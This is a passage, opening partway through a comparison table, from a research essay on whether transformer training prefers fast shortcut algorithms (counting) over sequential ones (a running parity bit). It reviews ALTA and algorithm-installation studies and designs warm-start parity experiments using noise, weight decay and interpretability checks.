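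| Start from the sequential algorithm and train with noise | Moves to the shortcut | Stays sequential | Stays sequential | Moves to whichever fills more volume | Stays sequential, since both fit the data |
| Label every step, then withdraw the labels | Sequential, then shortcut | Sequential throughout | No effect until the network is deep enough | Sequential, then whichever fills more volume | Sequential with labels, either one without |
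| Start from the sequential algorithm and charge for each step | Leaves it even at zero charge | Leaves it only above some charge | Leaves it only above some charge | Leaves it at zero charge if the shortcut fills more volume | Leaves it only above some charge |
| Sample random weights that fit the data | Shortcut less often than in trained networks | Shortcut less often than in trained networks | Sequential algorithm in neither group | Same mix as in trained networks | Mix changes with the data |
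| Use a task whose fast solution is hard to find | Fast solution, if training reaches both | Slow solution | Slow solution, if it fits | Whichever fills more volume | Whichever one the examples lead up to |

Adding layers can rule out a shortage of layers as the explanation, and sampling can rule out volume. But neither experiment can distinguish a speed preference from a learnability problem, because those two explanations predict the same result in both of those rows.

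Bai and colleagues' multiplication experiments removed step-by-step supervision, and the models stayed accurate. However, deleting the written steps also removed the tokens in which a sequential algorithm could have run. The models had learned a shallow tree, so the experiments did not test whether training would keep a slower algorithm that the models could still run.

### Adding layers: the ALTA experiments

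*ALTA* (Shaw, Cohan and colleagues, 2024) describes a programming language whose compiler turns a program into transformer weights. One of its parity programs updates a running parity bit once per layer, and another uses a single layer to count the ones. Shaw, Cohan and colleagues also trained networks deep enough for either algorithm.

The researchers trained ordinary transformers from scratch on strings of up to 20 bits, using either 8 or 40 layers. All the networks were perfect at those lengths. They then tested the networks on strings of 21 to 40 bits. A network that counts should fail when a string contains more ones than it saw in training, while some versions of the running bit should work at any length the network has enough layers for.

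For comparison, they also trained networks on execution traces, which record a program's intermediate results at every layer. In these runs, they trained only the feedforward weights and took the rest from the compiler. The table shows accuracy in percent. With relative positions, attention can target "one place to the left", while absolute positions number every place in the string.

| Training | Strings longer than 20 bits | Strings with more than 20 ones |
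|---|---|---|
| Traces of the running bit, relative positions | 100 | 100 |
| Traces of the running bit, absolute positions | 52 | 51 |
| Traces of counting | 78 | 50 |
| Final answers, 40 layers, shared weights, relative positions | 54 | 48 |
| Final answers, 40 layers, separate weights, relative positions | 55 | 51 |
| Final answers, 40 layers, shared weights, absolute positions | 52 | 51 |
| Final answers, 40 layers, separate weights, absolute positions | 50 | 51 |

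Shaw and colleagues conclude that all the networks trained on final answers behaved like the counting program. They point out that this program needs the fewest layers. However, it is longer than the running-bit program with relative positions, with 31 rules compared to 7.

The evidence for counting is weaker for the networks with absolute positions and for those with separate weights in each layer. The networks with absolute positions scored about 50% on both tests, but so did the network with absolute positions that was trained on traces of the running bit. A network with separate weights in each layer could learn the running bit in its first 20 layers and still fail on the 21st bit, because its later layers never had to perform an update.

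The clearest case is the 40-layer network with shared weights and relative positions. It applies the same layer 40 times, so one correct update rule would have been enough for strings of 40 bits, but it scored only 54%. This is evidence against the idea that shortcuts win because they need fewer correct layers, since a loop in this network needs only one. Networks with relative positions did succeed on some longer strings, but only when the number of ones was familiar from training, which suggests that they were counting the ones.

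These runs show that having too few layers does not explain the result, but they all started from random weights, so counting might have appeared because it is fast or because it is easy to find. The trace experiments show that the feedforward part of the running bit is learnable from step-wise labels, but Shaw and colleagues do not report removing the traces and continuing training on final answers alone.

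They found something similar on SCAN, a benchmark that turns commands such as "jump twice" into sequences of actions. Their compiled program solves it exactly but needs up to 512 layers. They trained networks with up to 256 encoder layers and 256 decoder layers, but extra layers did not improve performance on the difficult test sets.

### Starting from the sequential algorithm

A warm start would test learnability more directly. Researchers would put the sequential algorithm into a network's weights, then continue ordinary training with labels only for the final answer. If networks trained from scratch learn the shortcut but warm-started ones keep the sequential algorithm, the difficulty is probably in finding that algorithm.

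Researchers can install an algorithm by compiling a whole network or by modifying an existing one. *A CPU Inside an LLM* (2026) writes a circuit into a pretrained language model without gradient training. *Tracr-Injection* (2025) instead trains a pretrained model, layer by layer, to reproduce the internal representations of a compiled algorithm.

*InterpBench* (2024) trains ordinary-looking transformers to implement a chosen circuit. Its method copies activations between runs on different inputs and requires the answer to change as it would in the circuit. Training each network usually took one to eight hours on a single graphics card. *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* (2026) tried the method on 30 candidate programs, but for 21 of them the resulting transformers did not reproduce the program's behaviour on new inputs.

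Training on an algorithm's outputs is a less reliable way to install it. *Transformers Efficiently Perform In-Context Logistic Regression via Normalized Gradient Descent* (2026) describes a transformer that was trained on the outputs of a teacher running gradient descent but carried out normalised gradient descent instead.

None of these studies tests the question directly, because none reports continuing to train on ordinary labels after a sequential algorithm is installed to see whether a faster one replaces it.

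Such a test also cannot rule out a speed preference if the network already fits every training example perfectly. The gradient is then zero, so the network keeps its sequential algorithm whether or not a speed preference exists. Cross-entropy loss never quite reaches zero, but at a margin of 20 its slope is only about two billionths. SGD noise does not help, because it comes from differences between the gradients of individual examples, which vanish too.

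*Transformers learn to implement preconditioned gradient descent for in-context learning* (Ahn, Cheng and colleagues, 2023) proves that, in simplified transformers trained on regression problems, certain weight settings with zero gradient carry out L steps of an iterative method in L layers. Gradient descent that started exactly at one of these settings would stay there, whether or not it is biased toward faster algorithms.

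If training moves the weights away from an installed solution, that can be equally uninformative. In one setting in *On Mesa-Optimization in Autoregressively Trained Transformers* (2024), the gradient at a constructed solution is not zero, so training would move away from it. A nonzero gradient means that some nearby weights have a lower loss, and that alone would explain the move.

Shaw and colleagues proved a related result for compiled programs. If removing any rule, or any condition within a rule, would change the program's behaviour on some training input, and the penalty on weight size is weak enough, then a small change to any single feedforward weight increases the loss. This would help keep an installed algorithm in place. However, the theorem uses a loss that rewards matching the program's intermediate results. It does not cover training on final answers, or changes to several weights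 at once.

To give a speed preference a chance to show itself, researchers need something that keeps the weights moving. They could add weight decay, or a small random change to every weight at each update:

θ ← θ − η∇L(θ) + σξ

Here ξ is a vector of fresh random numbers and σ sets the strength of the noise. The noise lets the network move among parameter settings that fit the data about equally well. This test would still miss a preference that operates only while the network's first solution is forming.

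### An illustration: parity on eight bits in 12 layers

A hypothetical experiment could train a 12-layer transformer, with separate weights in each layer, to compute the parity of eight bits. The running bit takes eight layers, merging takes three and counting takes one, so all three algorithms fit.

There are only 256 possible strings, so the researchers can train networks on all of them. A network that gets every string right computes parity exactly, which rules out heuristics, although it might still have memorised the answers.

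**Installing the algorithms.** The researchers use ALTA to compile one program for the running bit and one for counting. They then use *InterpBench*'s method to train ordinary 12-layer networks to implement each program. The compiled weights are a poor starting point because ALTA's networks have no layer normalisation and multiply attention scores by a large constant (100 by default) to make attention nearly all-or-nothing. Weight decay might act on such weights for reasons unrelated to speed.

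The researchers choose pairs of networks with similar losses and similar total weight size. They then drop the intermediate labels and continue training the networks on final answers.

**Number of runs.** Each of the two algorithms is installed in ten networks, and training continues ten times from each network, giving 100 runs per algorithm in each condition. Another 100 runs per condition start from random weights. The four conditions are no weight decay or noise, weight decay alone, weak noise, and strong noise, so the experiment needs 1,200 runs of a very small network. If installation takes one to eight hours per network, as it usually did for *InterpBench*, the 20 networks need 20 to 160 hours, plus time for failed attempts.

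The number of runs matters because a switch might be rare. If none of 20 independent runs switches, the true rate could still be as high as 14% at 95% confidence, compared with 3% if none of 100 switches. Continuations from the same installed network are not fully independent, so the real limits would be somewhat higher.

**Identifying the algorithm.** The researchers can adapt the copying test that Li and colleagues used. They would run the model on two strings that differ only in their first bit, then replace the activations at one position in one run with those from the other. If the answer flips, that position carried the information about the first bit. The table shows which position would flip the answer in an ideal version of each algorithm.

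| After layer | Running bit | Merging | Counting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Position 1 | Position 2 | Position 8 |
| 2 | Position 2 | Position 4 | Position 8 |
| 3 | Position 3 | Position 8 | Position 8 |
| 7 | Position 7 | Position 8 | Position 8 |

A trained network might not start until layer 4, so the pattern of movement matters more than the exact layer. The researchers should repeat the test with other bits and at regular intervals during training to catch any switch as it happens.

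If the networks trained from scratch learn to count, while those that started with the running bit keep it even under noise, that would favour learnability as the explanation. If some networks trained from scratch learn the running bit, that would suggest shallower networks don't show it at least partly because they have too few layers.

Suppose instead that many networks switch from the running bit to counting under noise, and few switch the other way. Learnability alone would not predict this, because training started with the slow algorithm already in place. A preference for speed would predict it, but so would counting having a larger volume in parameter space or a smaller penalty from weight decay. If the switch happened only with weight decay, that would suggest weight size was the cause.

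Repeating the experiment with one shared layer applied 12 times would help separate these explanations. The running bit would then need only one correct update rule, so it should lose much of its disadvantage in volume and weight size. If networks still switched to counting, a preference for speed would be a better explanation than volume or weight size, and if they no longer switched, the reverse would be true.

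The running bit might survive only because the noise is too weak to move the network to another solution. To check whether the network can switch, the researchers can penalize computation explicitly. They let the network answer after any layer and add a penalty of τ for each layer it uses.

If networks switch to the faster algorithm when τ is 0.01 but not when it is zero, they can learn it, but ordinary training does little to favor it. If they don't switch even when τ is large, they may be unable to learn it, so their failure to switch at zero is little evidence about whether ordinary training favors it.

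**Installing both algorithms at once.** Another way around this problem is to give each network both circuits, in separate parts of its activations, with each supplying half of the final score. Training can then shift the network gradually from one circuit to the other while its answers stay correct. If the margins are small, cross-entropy loss still provides a gradient at first.

The researchers would disable each circuit in turn and measure how much it contributes to the score as training continues. If counting's contribution consistently grows while the running bit's shrinks, something in training favours counting. The comparison is somewhat unfair because the running bit passes through more layers and so has more weights that could strengthen its output. Varying the number of idle layers and the weight decay would show how much each affects the result.

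### When the fast solution is hard to find

Parity can also be a fast solution that training is unlikely to find. Suppose each input contains eight shuffles of five objects, followed by 50 extra bits, and the model must predict whether a certain object ends in an odd-numbered place. The extra bits are random, except that the parity of ten of them always matches the answer.

A network could count the ones among those ten bits in a single layer, but it would have to find the right set of bits among about 10 billion possible sets. It could instead track the shuffles, which takes eight layers if it applies them one at a time or three if it merges them. The researchers could make tracking easier to learn by providing labels after every shuffle, and they could remove the labels later.

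If networks trained from scratch track the shuffles, this would show that training can settle on a slower solution when the faster one is hard to find. A preference for speed could still exist, because it can't affect the outcome until the network has found both solutions. Some runs should therefore start with both circuits installed. If the network then moves towards the ten-bit solution, speed may matter, although that solution might also have smaller weights or occupy more volume in parameter space.

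### What could mislead the researchers?

Noise may break a solution for reasons unrelated to its speed. *Why are Sensitive Functions Hard for Transformers?* (2024) proves that, for long enough inputs, even arbitrarily small changes to a transformer that computes parity lead to a high loss. Such changes should do less damage with eight-bit inputs, but a solution that updates a running bit across eight layers may still have more places to fail than one that counts in a single layer.

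If noise destroys the running bit and accuracy falls to 50%, the network has lost its installed solution and is again learning from the final answer. If it then learns to count, it may have done so because counting was the easiest solution to find, not because it runs faster. Researchers should therefore record accuracy throughout and tally these runs separately from those that switch while still answering correctly.

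Finding a solution by sampling random weights is difficult even on eight-bit strings. A network that labelled strings by coin flips would get all 256 right about once in 10⁷⁷ draws. The odds are probably worse for transformers. *Understanding the Parameter Space Geometry of Transformers Encoding Boolean Functions* (Kövér, Butoi and colleagues, 2026) shows that functions like parity fill a vanishingly small part of the weight space, which random starting weights are very likely to miss. Researchers would therefore have to estimate the volume around solutions they already have.

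One experiment is to change the weights slightly and count the independent ways the predictions can change. If there are r ways and the loss rises quadratically in each, the volume of weights with a loss below ε shrinks roughly as ε^(r/2). For addition modulo 5, Lžičař (2026) calculates in *Same Function, Different Mechanism* that r is 100 for a lookup table and 4 for a shared rule, even when their predictions are identical. Reducing ε tenfold would shrink the volume by a factor of 10⁵⁰ for the table and 100 for the rule.

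However, the number depends on which changes the researcher allows. Lžičař measured 100 for a trained network when all its weights could vary, but four for the same network when the changes had to preserve the shared rule. Untrained networks gave the same two values. Lžičař therefore warns that this kind of measurement doesn't identify the algorithm a network has learned or predict how training will proceed. In the parity experiment, the researchers would have to vary all the weights in both groups. The count might then be the same for both algorithms, so they should also measure how steeply the loss rises.

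Extra labels can change which algorithm a network learns, as well as how easily it learns one, as the parity labels did in Li and colleagues' shuffling experiments. They also pretrained networks from scratch on artificial documents made of shuffle symbols grouped into topics. These networks always learned plain merging, although the documents contained no labels for the shuffling task. Pretraining on random symbols had no effect, so extra training alone does not explain the result.

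The placement of labels also affects how many examples a model needs. *On the "Induction Bias" in Sequence Models* (2026) compared intermediate results written out as a chain of thought with intermediate results aligned to the input positions. On one state-tracking task with sequences of up to 20 steps, transformers needed about 1,700 examples with a chain of thought and 2 million with aligned labels. Recurrent networks did better with aligned labels. A chain of thought also adds serial depth, so better supervision may not be the only reason transformers needed fewer examples with it.

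To test fairly what happens when labels are withdrawn, researchers could train one group of networks with labels for the running bit and another with equally detailed labels for merging. If both groups keep their algorithm after the labels are removed, early training probably determines which algorithm a network ends up using. If both end up counting, something still favours counting later in training.

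Reporting only the best run, as Liu and colleagues did, would hide how often training finds each solution, which is the question here. Li and colleagues found that GPT-2 models split roughly evenly between two methods, whether or not they had been pretrained. The best of those models would reveal only one method. Models that used plain merging also tended to generalise better, so selecting for accuracy would favour that method.

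Accuracy cannot identify the algorithm either, as the ALTA networks with absolute positions show. Small classifiers that read the running state from each layer can help identify it. For example, after four of the eight layers, a network using the running bit would have the parities of only the first four prefixes available, while a network using merging would have all eight.

But a classifier can find information that the network does not use, so researchers also need to change the activations and see whether the answer changes. Even a match on both tests would not be proof. *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP* (2026) offers a further check by translating a trained transformer into a program and removing the parts that do not affect its behaviour, which often leaves a program short enough to read. If that program contains a loop or chain of updates where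 the interventions also found one, the identification is much more secure than it would be with either result alone.
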